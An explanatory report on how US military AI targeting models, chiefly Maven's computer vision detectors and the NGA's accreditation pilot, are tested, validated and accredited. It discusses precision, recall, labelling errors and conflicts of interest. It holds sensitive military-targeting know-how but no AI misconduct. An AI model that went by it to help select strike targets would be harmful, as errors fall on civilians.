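# How military AI models for targeting are tested and accredited

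## What testing, evaluation and accreditation mean for a military AI model

Armed forces and defence intelligence agencies use computer vision models, which find and label objects in images or video, to search satellite and drone imagery for objects such as missile launchers, ships and vehicles. Some of these finds lead to a target nomination, a proposal to put a person, place or object forward for attack. The best-known programme of this kind in the United States is Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone video. Its main software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, now has components for command and control, target intelligence and battle damage assessment (Defense One, 2026), and includes a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used that chatbot through Maven to generate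 and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

A military AI model for targeting can go through several checks before and during its use. Test and evaluation means running the model under set conditions and using the resulting data to judge whether it does what its users need. Accreditation is an authority's official decision that the model is acceptable for a stated purpose. Security officials decide whether the software may run on a government network, and lawyers may review it as they would a weapon. People loosely call a model "approved" after any of these checks, but it can pass one without passing the others, and none of them is a decision to strike a particular target.

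### From a satellite image to a strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a stretch of desert where a mobile missile launcher may be hidden. Software cuts the photograph into tiles and runs a computer vision model on each one. Where the pixels resemble the launchers in its training data, the model returns a box, a label and a confidence score. A person sees only the detections that score above a chosen threshold. Testers can evaluate this step separately, using images whose contents they already know.

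An imagery analyst then reviews the detection, perhaps by looking at older images of the same spot, and accepts or rejects it. A score for the model alone doesn't account for the analyst's decisions. To learn how the two perform together, testers have to watch analysts use the model on realistic tasks. They also have to measure the analysts' own error rate.

If the reviewer accepts the launcher, it can enter the targeting process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides that process into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of available weapons and other capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the results. The detection belongs to target development. Once someone has named the launcher as a potential target, staff open an electronic folder on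 it, add intelligence about what it does and why it matters, and place it on a candidate target list when the folder meets the command's quality standards. For a precision weapon, they also need an aimpoint, whose coordinates a certified analyst measures. The analyst's certificate covers measuring locations, which is a different skill from recognising the objects there.

The next step, vetting, is optional under this doctrine. The commander can ask intelligence agencies to assess a target that carries a high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may serve civilians as well as the enemy's forces. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. The agencies' assessment is meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty, and it does not bind the commander. An agency that gives one does not share the risk of the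 strike.

Vetted candidates then go to a board or similar body for what the doctrine calls target validation. The board considers whether the target fits the commander's objectives and guidance, and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and staff on these questions. The commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves the final prioritised list. Testers also use the word "validation", but they mean something different by it. When a board validates a launcher as a target, its judgement is about that launcher and does not show how often the model is right.

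This sequence suits targets that staff know about in advance. If a mobile launcher appears and may leave within the hour, the command uses dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24-hour period, and may act on less detailed information about the target. The first identification then probably matters more, because fewer people have time to question it. In both cases, the command remains responsible for the intelligence behind the target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a joint force must ensure that target intelligence meets its commander's requirements even when a supporting agency produced it. An agency may therefore accredit a model for its own analysts while a different organisation is responsible for the target.

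### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Pentagon formally defines verification, validation and accreditation in its instruction on models and simulations, number 5000.61. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), took effect on 17 September 2024 and replaced one from 2009. Verification determines whether a model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

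For the launcher detector, verification would check, for example, whether the software reads the image formats in the specification and reports coordinates in the right system. Validation would compare its detections with known launchers in imagery like that of the intended theatre. An accrediting official could then accept version 3 of the model for drawing analysts' attention to possible launchers in daylight optical images of open desert. That decision would not cover radar images, cities, or a workflow in which the same software's detections become target nominations without an analyst's review.

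A statement of intended use has to describe the class of problem, how the user will apply the model and the type of output. The accreditation record has to identify the version, the intended use, the criteria, the data sources with their dates, the known limitations and the person or body that made the decision. The instruction sets no minimum score. Each accreditation has its own criteria, and the whole effort is to be "flexible, tailorable, and adaptable" and in proportion to the risk. A model can therefore be properly accredited against undemanding criteria, so an outsider learns more from the criteria than from the fact that the model was accredited.

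The instruction may also not fit targeting models well, because it concerns models that imitate something, such as terrain or an enemy's forces. For example, it makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for representations of foreign forces and gives the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) the lead on terrain. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations that support operational and live-fire tests. A detector sorts pixels rather than imitating a launcher, so validating one means comparing its output with ground truth, the answers against which a test scores a model. Those answers are usually labels made by people, who sometimes mislabel things. "Accreditation" can also have a broader meaning. The NGA's pilot scheme for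 accrediting image-recognition models evaluates a programme's development and test procedures, according to its director's remarks to reporters in Defense Daily.

Most of the evidence for accreditation comes from tests, which the US Air Force has traditionally run in two stages. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study by a committee of the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, gives the history of these stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specifications and the contract. In operational testing, people like its future users try to accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions. After operational testing, the Air Force either sent an aircraft to its units or, if it had failed, returned it to the engineers.

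The launcher detector would need both developmental and operational testing. Scoring it on labelled tiles is developmental testing. An operational test would have analysts use it on a night shift, with cloud in half the images and a commander waiting for an answer. For AI, however, the committee found no clear distinction between the two stages. It also found that industry's testing tools measured accuracy in isolation and did not yet fully address the system around the model, although one developer had cut model evaluation time from months to hours through work on Maven.

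### Permission to run the software, and legal review

An authority to operate is permission to run software on a government network. The official who grants it assesses the software's security, including who can log in, how the system protects its data, which known flaws remain in the code and what an intruder could do with them. A secure detector could obtain this permission even if it mistook every lorry for a launcher. Until 2014 the Pentagon's security process had "certification and accreditation" in its name, so a system described as "accredited" in an older document may have passed only a security review.

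Legal review of weapons has a separate origin in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether a force can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. Test results matter because a lawyer can hardly answer that question without knowing how the weapon behaves. Whether a particular strike is lawful is a separate question for the commander and legal adviser at the time.

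It is unsettled whether Article 36 applies to software that only proposes targets. The argument for review is that such software can shape what a force attacks as much as a guidance system does, and that a flaw in it repeats across every target it proposes. The argument against is that a person still decides, and that states do not ordinarily review maps or binoculars as weapons. The second argument weakens as the person does less, so the legal question depends partly on how much that person actually checks the proposed targets. The protocol does not resolve the question, and it leaves each state to conduct its own review with no duty to publish the result.

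### Why a learned model needs other tests

A conventional missile's behaviour follows largely from its drawings, parts and code, so engineers can use these to work out what to test. A neural network's rule for recognising a launcher comes from training rather than from an engineer. Developers give the network labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. A network trained only on examples of launchers on pale sand in summer may miss one under snow or netting, or may have learned to respond to the sand.

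Testers must therefore examine the training data too. The chip maker NVIDIA told the National Academies committee that developers of self-driving cars ask whether each training sample is a valid example of what the model will meet, and whether the set includes every sample that could affect safety. Even the validity of the samples was hard to demonstrate. The committee was certain that deployed models would meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways, and it warned that a mislabelled object could inform a targeting decision.

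In 2023, most of these models did not keep learning in the field, as the National Academies committee explained. Their developers trained and tested them before deployment, and the underlying calculation was generally deterministic. Their performance could still drift because the inputs changed, through sensor noise, weather, gaps in the data or faulty equipment. Under such conditions, the models often failed in ways that were brittle and hard to predict. An enemy can add to the difficulty with paint and decoys. A test score may therefore be correct when it is measured but tell a commander little about how the model will perform months later.

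Testers cannot test a model on every possible input. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) on developmental testing explains that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, among other reasons because their outputs are unpredictable, they are sensitive to small changes in input, and some models are opaque. The number of possible images is also too large. A single greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 65,536 possible versions. Testers can only use a sample, which supports conclusions about images that resemble it.

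When a model is updated, testers have to repeat earlier tests (regression testing) as well as add new ones, because retraining changes weights throughout the network and can make the model worse on old imagery even as it improves on new. The National Academies study describes an early case from Maven. In 2019 and 2020, a new version of a computer vision model already in use scored worse than its predecessor. Every earlier update had improved on the last, and adding more test data did not change the result. Operational users needed the update immediately, but the team waited for an explanation rather than assume the tests were at fault and release it. They found that the vendor had lost several key data scientists, and that their replacements, who knew the model less well, had delivered a version that wasn't sufficiently tested. The vendor's model was retrained and passed later tests.

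The case is good evidence for independent testing, because the vendor's own results would have led to the weaker model being accepted. It is less useful as evidence about Maven's general standards, because the study gives no scores for either version and its committee included Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led the programme.

Shanahan has since argued that the pace of updates is itself the difficulty. Older Air Force software received block upgrades every couple of years, which left time for each stage of testing, whereas AI updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years", he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Under the Pentagon's instruction, an accreditation record names a version, so, read strictly, the decision must be revisited after each update. Fully retesting every minor change would leave users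 with outdated models, but approving changes without testing would make the original accreditation meaningless. As a middle course, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently judges whether systems work in realistic use, recommended operational testing before the release of any substantive update to systems that can produce lethal effects or lead directly to them. The National Academies committee agreed. The effect of this rule depends on who decides which updates are substantive. The committee also noted that the Air Force units that would receive such models had no capacity to monitor, retrain or recertify them.

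### Precision, recall and the rarity of targets

The National Academies study reports that Maven's testers scored each computer vision model on several measures. The two basic ones are precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects present that it detects.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 image tiles, 50 of which contain a launcher. It flags 40 of those 50 tiles and 60 of the 950 empty ones. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its precision is 40%, because 40 of its 100 alarms are right. Its false alarm rate, the share of empty tiles that it flags, is 60 out of 950, or about 6.3%. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide here because the model is right about 930 tiles, or 93%, while a program that never flagged anything would be right about 950 and find no launchers.

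Now take the same model to a region where only 5 tiles in 1,000 hold a launcher, and assume the same error rates. It finds 4 of the 5. It also flags 6.3% of the 995 empty tiles, which is about 63. Of 67 alarms, 4 are right, and precision has fallen to about 6%. The general relation, with *r* for recall, *f* for the false alarm rate and *p* for the share of tiles that hold a launcher, is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

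The table adds a test set in which half the tiles hold a launcher.

| Tiles with a launcher, per 1,000 | Launchers found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 32 | 80% | 93% |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | 63 | 80% | 6% |

A vendor could honestly report any of these precision figures for the same model. Testers also have a sound reason to use test sets that are rich in targets. At 5 launchers per 1,000 tiles, they would have to label 10,000 tiles to collect 50 launchers, and with only 5 launchers, a single miss changes recall by 20 percentage points. So they gather images of places where they know launchers stood. This works well enough for measuring recall, but it inflates precision, and the inflation grows as launchers become more common in the test set than on the battlefield.

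Maven scored models on withheld data that the vendors had never seen, which shows whether a model has merely memorised its training set. This safeguard does not solve the problem here, because withheld images can be just as crowded with targets. The remedy is to publish the false alarm rate and recompute precision for the expected share of targets. The result is still rough, because in war nobody knows how many launchers are out there and the false alarm rate varies with location. It might fall over blank desert and rise over a port full of cranes and lorries.

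Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but causes the model to miss more launchers. To get back to 40% precision in the sparse region with recall still at 80%, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 63 to 6. Measures that combine precision and recall have the same weakness. The F-score, which Maven's testers also used, is usually the harmonic mean of the two, and it drops from 53% to 11% between the last two rows of the table. Scores also depend on how much a detection's box must overlap the labelled box to count as correct. Testers measure this overlap as a proportion called intersection over union, and a looser requirement yields better scores from the same output.

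Whether 6% precision is bad depends on the use. If the model's job is to narrow 1,000 tiles to 67 for a careful analyst, it has saved that analyst a great deal of work, though the launcher it missed is now less likely to be noticed. If the detections become target nominations after only a glance, 63 of the 67 could lead to a strike on the wrong thing. Maven began with no formal requirement defining what performance was acceptable for each use. Users accepted a model mainly by agreeing with the Maven team that it had performed adequately under operational conditions. Since none of them had worked with AI before, the team first had to translate the scores into terms they could use.

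## The US geospatial agency's accreditation of image-recognition models

In Maven's first years, its team and its users agreed model by model on what was good enough. The NGA, which analyses satellite and aerial images for military commanders and the rest of the US government, took over the imagery side of Maven in January 2023 and has since begun to set a common standard. In 2024 it started a pilot scheme for this, the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM.

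### The launch of the pilot

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, announced the AGAIM pilot to defence reporters in Washington on 30 August 2024. In a press release four days later, NGA (2024) described accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". The pilot is for the whole National System for Geospatial Intelligence, which includes nearly everyone who makes or uses such intelligence. Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) lists its members as including the intelligence agencies, the military services, the combatant commands, foreign partners, companies and universities. Whitworth hoped that the Pentagon and the other intelligence agencies would later follow the NGA's lead.

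His main reason was positive identification, reasonable certainty that an object is what the attacker believes it to be. He warned in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* that if a poor model spoils that identification, the United States or an alliance may end up apologising. He also linked the pilot to distinction, the law-of-war rule that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. After more than 35 years in the service, he called distinction one of the hardest things in targeting. He wanted all developers of these models to work to the same standards, and he hoped to calm the fear that "code takes over and makes decisions", as Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) quoted him.

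A better model can help analysts distinguish military targets from civilian ones, for example by telling a missile launcher from a lorry. But analysts usually need evidence from outside the image, such as where the lorry came from or an intercepted call, to judge whether it is carrying ammunition or flour. They could therefore misjudge a convoy's purpose even if an accredited model labelled every vehicle correctly.

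DefenseScoop reported that the pilot covers generative models as well as traditional computer vision, although Whitworth emphasized visual models. He mentioned visual transformers, neural networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The NGA planned to evaluate models by maturity, which presumably means that an early prototype would have to meet different requirements from a model already in use.

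Whitworth told reporters that the agency was addressing "just the quality of the model" and not necessarily autonomy. That boundary is awkward because NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists, among the agency's objectives, delivering computer vision models to the armed services for use on autonomous systems. False alarms that a careful analyst would weed out could lead a drone using the same model to attack the wrong thing.

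### Judging a procedure and measuring an error rate

The NGA's definition concerns a developer's procedures, but other descriptions of the pilot also cover the models themselves. SpaceNews, a trade publication, wrote in 2024 of guidelines for evaluating the performance and accuracy of models. In an announcement about its chief AI officer, the NGA said the aim was to ensure that models are reliable, safe and trustworthy. These accounts may be compatible, because assessors of a test procedure normally ask for the test results, and a programme with very poor results would struggle to show that its methods were sound. Still, an assessor who reads a developer's results has not measured the model's errors independently, and even an independent measurement may come from a different part of the world from where the model will be used.

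To judge the developer's procedure for the launcher detector, an assessor could ask where the training images came from, whether the team kept its test images separate, who wrote the labels, and how the team decides that an update is ready. The assessor could answer most of these questions from documents and interviews.

Measuring the detector's error rate in a particular theatre requires a separate test. Testers need recent images of that theatre and evidence of where the launchers were, preferably from a source other than the images. They then run the model at the confidence threshold that analysts use and count the missed launchers and false alarms, keeping separate tallies for desert and forest, and for clear skies and haze.

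A developer could pass the first kind of check and still have a model that fails the second. For example, a detector might find 80% of launchers in desert images but only 45% in snowy pine forest, because its training data included hardly any snowy forest. The developer may have documented this gap honestly, and an assessor may have praised the documentation, but a commander in the forest would still have a model that misses more than half of the launchers.

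Theatre measurements also have a weakness because targets are scarce. If testers locate 50 launchers and the model finds 40, the estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the model finds 160 of 200 launchers, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Both calculations assume that the launchers are independent cases, so they would not apply to 50 photographs of the same vehicle. At the start of a war, testers may have no confirmed launchers in the theatre, and the developer's procedure may be the only evidence available to examine.

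Judging a developer's procedures also makes frequent updates easier to handle. If the developer reliably tests its own updates, the accreditor can rely on that process instead of testing each update itself. But the process can get worse without any change in the paperwork. It took the government's own tests to catch the weaker Maven update of 2019 and 2020.

Users sometimes find errors that testers have missed. Via Satellite's report on AGAIM (2024) cited a Georgetown University study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses Maven Smart System. Operators there disabled algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. This was sensible, but relying on operators to notice errors is a poor substitute for measurement because they see only some of them. An analyst can recognise that a false alarm on the screen is really a fuel tanker, but has nothing to check when the model misses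 a launcher. The same study reported that the corps's targeting cell of 20 people matched the performance of a cell of some 2,000 during the Iraq war. The reduction in staff is the system's attraction, but it also leaves fewer people to notice errors.

### The 90-day campaign of 2026

By the spring of 2026, the NGA was inviting companies to submit their own models for accreditation. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, told the GEOINT Symposium in Colorado on 3 May that the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build frontier AI models from scratch, and he asked industry to fill the gap. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) described the "A-GAME Computer Vision Model Accreditation Campaign", which was to run through 21 July, as the immediate way for companies to do so. According to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, companies would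 go through a 90-day process to validate their algorithms for national security applications. If the campaign itself lasts 90 days, it opened around 22 April.

Firms have a commercial reason to take part. SpaceNews reported that accredited models could give them an advantage in competing for government contracts, because buyers would consider the models vetted for operational use. Under one programme, Luno, the NGA buys finished analysis, such as reports of changes at a site, from commercial suppliers. *NGA Widens Commercial Access to Satellite Data, AI Analytics* (Jamison, 2026) puts Luno's value at $500 million. Sandra Auchter, the agency's head of commercial operations, estimated that 85 to 90% of the Luno contracts awarded so far use some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says*. The NGA (2026)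 also invited defence firms to discuss upcoming contracts at an industry day on AI on 10 July, eleven days before the campaign was due to close.

"Vetted for operational use" is a much stronger claim than a finding that a developer's methods are sound, and a hurried procurement officer could easily confuse the two. The officer would also need to know which objects, sensors and regions the NGA considered when it accredited the model. Otherwise, a company that sells a ship detector for monitoring trade could rely on the same accreditation in a contract for finding camouflaged warships.

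Ninety days is enough time to review a developer's records and run a model on stored images, but it is short for observing how performance changes over time. A campaign from late April to late July misses the northern winter, so new images alone would leave snow, low sun and bare trees largely untested. The NGA could test those conditions with images from its archive, which is one advantage it has over almost any other tester.

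Outsiders can't tell how demanding the scheme is. In its 2024 release, the NGA published no criteria or passing score, did not describe the test data, and did not say whether an accreditation expires after a set time or lapses when the developer retrains the model. It reported no results, since the pilot had only begun. The SpaceNews and SpaceWatch.Global accounts of the 2026 campaign also omit these details and the number of models the agency had accredited or refused.

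Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NGA published the share of each type of launcher that a model detects under each type of netting, an enemy would know which netting works best. The same argument hardly applies to the rule on expiry or the number of refusals. The number of refusals would be especially useful, because an accreditor that has never refused a model may have low standards, though it may also have seen only good models, and outsiders can't tell which.

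### Where the ground truth comes from

Any accuracy figure the NGA considers depends on labels. Whitworth described labelling to Breaking Defense as a person identifying an object and then giving the model that information in a form it can use. In practice, a labeller draws a box around a vehicle and picks its type from a list.

The agency buys data labelling on a large scale. In July 2024 it gave Scale AI, a data-labelling company, a one-year, $24 million contract to label data for Maven, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. The agency intended this contract as a bridge to a larger one, Sequoia, for which it sought bids that September. Sequoia can run for up to seven years and has a ceiling of $708 million. Spending the full amount evenly over seven years would come to about $101 million a year, roughly four times the rate of the bridge contract. However, Sequoia also serves programmes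 other than Maven, and the agency may spend less than the ceiling.

The NGA awarded the contract in September 2025 to a smaller company, Enabled Intelligence, which specialises in labelling for classified systems. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported that the award became public only in November, after a government shutdown. According to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* (2025), the company's partners include BAE Systems and the satellite company Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence.

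Besides contractors, the NGA's own analysts also supply labels. They record what they see in images in a structured form, and the agency wants to convert more of these observations into labels. This is economical and draws on people who know the subject, but it limits what a test can show. If analysts' labels are the answers, a model can at best agree with them, and correctly spotting a launcher they overlooked counts as a false alarm. To show that a model does better than analysts, testers need answers from better evidence than the analysts had, such as a sharper image or a report from someone who stood next to the launcher. On its page about AI, the NGA credits Maven with improving the accuracy of its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures there.

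Labelling errors also distort the scores of good models, sometimes badly. In August 2026, Enabled Intelligence announced a partnership with the AI company Seekr that was to preserve a labelling accuracy standard of 95%, according to Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*. The figure is the companies' own, and its meaning depends on what they are counting. If 100 of 2,000 image tiles each contain a launcher, and labellers are wrong about 5% of the tiles of each kind, they will overlook 5 launchers and mark launchers on 95 empty tiles. The answer key will then list 190 launchers, half of which don't exist. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 real launchers, 95 of which are in the key, so testers would record its precision as 95% and its recall as 50%.

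Labellers rarely mark a launcher where there is only bare sand, so the damage would usually be smaller than this. If 95% means that 95 of every 100 boxes marked "launcher" contain one, the answer key is much better. But when targets are rare, testers need separate figures for how often labellers miss a real object and how often they mark one that isn't there.

Under the partnership, Seekr is to build AI agents that speed up labelling and quality checks. Agents could catch careless mistakes, such as a box around the wrong vehicle, but they could also make the labels less independent of the models. If an agent wrongly proposes "launcher" and a tired person accepts it, a detector with similar training data may make the same mistake, and the test will count it as correct. One safeguard would be to have people label the test images without seeing any machine's suggestion, and to use the agents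 only on training data.

### Images on which labellers disagree

Even careful labellers will disagree about some images. From above, a launcher under netting can look like a lorry, and a low-resolution image may not show which it is. According to a blog post from the geospatial conference DGI, expert "truth" is often provisional and depends on perception and context as much as on data. A labelling contractor has to turn such judgements into entries in a list.

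The contractor could take a majority vote. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be correct about 90% of the time. But if all three learned from the same reference guide, a good decoy may fool them all and produce a unanimous wrong answer. The contractor could also send disputed images to a senior analyst, which costs more and relies heavily on that analyst's skill. Or it could record the disagreement, for example by marking an image as "launcher" with a weight of two-thirds.

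Discarding disputed images is the easiest solution and the most dangerous one for a test set. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of real launchers, and labellers agree on 800 and disagree on 200. A model finds 90% of the launchers in the clear images and 50% in the disputed ones. If testers discard the disputed images, they will report a recall of 90%, but recall over the full set is 82% (720 + 100 launchers found). Analysts would also most want help with the disputed images, where an enemy has probably worked hardest to hide the launchers.

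NGA's (2024) public summary of the Sequoia tender does not explain what the contractor must do with such images, and the agency posted the full request for proposals on a classified website. Breaking Defense described labelling as work in which large numbers of people review each piece of data to ensure its accuracy, but that description does not specify how many must agree or who makes the final decision. An overruled labeller has in effect recorded an objection to an identification. If the contractor keeps only the final label, neither the developer nor the accreditor will know that anyone disagreed.

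An accreditor of procedures should find this one of the easier things to check. The assessor could ask for the rate of disagreement by type of object and sensor, and for the model's separate score on disputed images. A developer who can't produce either figure probably doesn't know how the model performs on hard cases.

### Training certificates and the label on machine-made products

Alongside AGAIM, the NGA launched a training programme called GEOINT Responsible AI Training, or GREAT. It held pilot classes in April and May 2024 and planned to eventually open the course to anyone in the national geospatial system who develops or uses AI for geospatial intelligence. The course has versions for developers and users, and teaches both groups to assess risk and responsibility. The NGA wants the course to make the law of armed conflict and the reduction of collateral damage part of how the agency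 uses AI. Those who take the certification sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly.

Public descriptions of GREAT mention instruction and a pledge, but not a test of how accurately users accept or reject a model's detections. By contrast, the work of analysts certified to measure target coordinates can be checked against known positions. GREAT may well make users more alert to a model's limits. For example, a developer who has taken the course might be quicker to ask how a model performs in snow. To measure this effect, an agency could give analysts the same set of detections before and after the course and count their mistakes.

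In June 2025, the agency also began putting a standard notice on intelligence products that its AI systems generate, a frame with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth told Breaking Defense that the notice shows the product "has not been touched by human hands", which commanders, the defence secretary and the president ought to know. The system generates the notice automatically and includes the type of AI involved, Executive Gov reported. Whitworth believed that the NGA was the first American intelligence agency to use such a notice routinely.

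This is useful to a commander, who otherwise could not tell a machine's report from an analyst's. It may prompt a second look before a detection becomes a target nomination. It may help less over time, because readers will probably stop noticing the frame if most products carry it. Readers also need to know how often products of that type are wrong, but the words "machine-generated" apply equally to a model with 93% precision and one with 6%.

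The wording also leaves a gap. By Whitworth's description, the frame goes on products that no person has touched. If an analyst glances at a detection for a few seconds and passes it on, it would not carry the frame, and the reader may assume it was properly reviewed. A more informative notice would give the time the reviewer spent or the checks they made. The agency could also add the model's version and the conditions it is accredited for, which would connect the notice to AGAIM and let a commander see when someone is using a model accredited for deserts in a forest.

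### The agency as developer, buyer and accreditor

The NGA has a stake in many of the models it might accredit. DefenseScoop reported in 2024 that the agency managed the entire development pipeline for Maven's computer vision. It also buys labels and software, including software from Palantir under a $646 million contract awarded in September 2025. The same official has also had to both promote and oversee AI. Mark Munsell remained director of data and digital innovation when the agency made him its chief AI officer, and his new duties included recommending AI projects, speeding up AI adoption, and establishing governance through AGAIM and GREAT.

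All of this means that refusing accreditation could hurt the people who decide on it, though it doesn't show that the agency has accredited a bad model. A refusal might force them to delay a programme that their own directorate runs, or to tell a combatant command that a tool it is waiting for isn't ready. The pressure for speed has grown since the pilot began. According to SpaceWatch.Global, a new Rapid Capabilities Office is to cut acquisition times from years to weeks. In Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026), Whitworth's successor presents the push for AI as part of a quick change across the whole agency.

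The agency created separate posts for directors of AI mission, AI programmes and AI standards, Executive Gov reported, and Whitworth gave the standards director the job of keeping AI development in line with American values and the rules of engagement. A separate standards post is better than none, but its value depends on whether the holder can stop a model that the director of programmes wants to field, and on who settles disagreements between the two.

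Still, there is a strong case for keeping the work inside the agency. Few other organisations have the images, cleared staff and secure networks that a serious test requires. Judging a model for radar images takes people who know how a launcher looks on radar, and many of them work for the NGA or its contractors. The agency's analysts will also have to use the models, so they have their own reasons to reject bad ones. An in-house team can also be strict with a supplier, as the Maven team was when it held back the weaker update.

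That team, however, was checking someone else's work. As the NGA buys more models and builds fewer, it will more often be testing models made by others, so the 2026 campaign is less troubling in this respect than an internal scheme would be. Markham's remark about expertise raises a different doubt. Testers need to know how such models fail, even if they couldn't build one themselves, and an agency that stops building models may gradually lose that knowledge.

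Buying more also creates conflicts of interest among suppliers. BAE Systems is a partner in the Sequoia labelling contract and can compete for work under Luno B, the part of Luno that covers human activity and situational awareness. A firm that helped label the test images and also submitted a model could know the answers in advance, or its model could have learned its own labellers' habits. The NGA could prevent this by keeping the test labels with a separate team, and an assessor would want proof that it had done so.

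The NGA could give up some control over testing while its own specialists still run the tests and interpret the images. An outside body with clearances, perhaps DOT&E or one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, could choose the test images for a sample of models and receive every result, including those of models that failed. The results could stay classified, while the outside body published how many models it had retested and how often it disagreed with the agency's decision.

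## The Pentagon's rules for testing AI, and how far they are followed

DOT&E wrote the Pentagon's main rules for the operational testing of AI, so it may look like a natural outside tester for the NGA's models. The rules, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect on 9 December 2024. Two months later, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gave separate advice to engineers who test systems during development. In May 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to give up most of its civilian posts.

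### What the manual and the guidebook cover

The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Pentagon buys through its acquisition system, including highly secret ones. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because DOT&E considers this the most mature area for such tests. The launcher detector is a typical case. The manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until methods for testing them mature. So it has no procedures for a chatbot that ranks targets, such as the one Central Command used through Maven. The Pentagon's general instruction on operational testing, 5000.98, presumably still applies to a programme that includes such a chatbot. The guidebook also leaves testing generative AI to a later edition.

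The armed services and defence agencies must follow the procedures in the manual. Programmes on DOT&E's oversight list need its approval to depart from them. The guidebook is advice, which programmes are generally free to ignore. For that reason, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, left guidance out of its assessment of the Pentagon's test policies in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

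### Test data

The Department of Defense manual divides a model's data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the government's testers so both can check the finished model in the same way. The fourth, the independent test set, has no images in common with the others, and the developers never see it. It must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data, and allow for faulty inputs. The programme manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test sets.

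The fourth set matters because developers can benefit from luck in a test they have seen, even unintentionally. Suppose they build 20 versions of the launcher detector, each with a true recall of 80%, and try them all on the same 50 launchers. If the scores vary independently, the best version will typically score about 90%. In practice the versions would make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller, but the best version's score would still tend to be too high unless it was tested again on new launchers.

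A test set also needs the right mixture of conditions. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and whether they contain the combinations of features that occur in the field. For the launcher detector, suppose terrain, weather, camouflage and camera angle each have three possible values, which makes 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen combinations can cover all 54 pairs of values, such as snowy ground with netting or haze with a low camera angle, but they cover only 36 of the 108 possible groups of three. If the detector fails only when snowy ground, haze and netting occur together, it could easily pass the test.

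The Department of Defense guidebook says that measures for comparing a data set with the operating environment are "generally lacking", and that testers will probably have to rely on expert judgement until later tests. The Pentagon's instruction on models requires someone to verify, validate and accredit the data too, but when the guidebook came out there was no official guidance on how to do it. The guidebook also describes an error called "giraffing", in which a model finds giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many giraffes. A detector trained mostly on images with launchers could similarly find launchers in images of empty desert.

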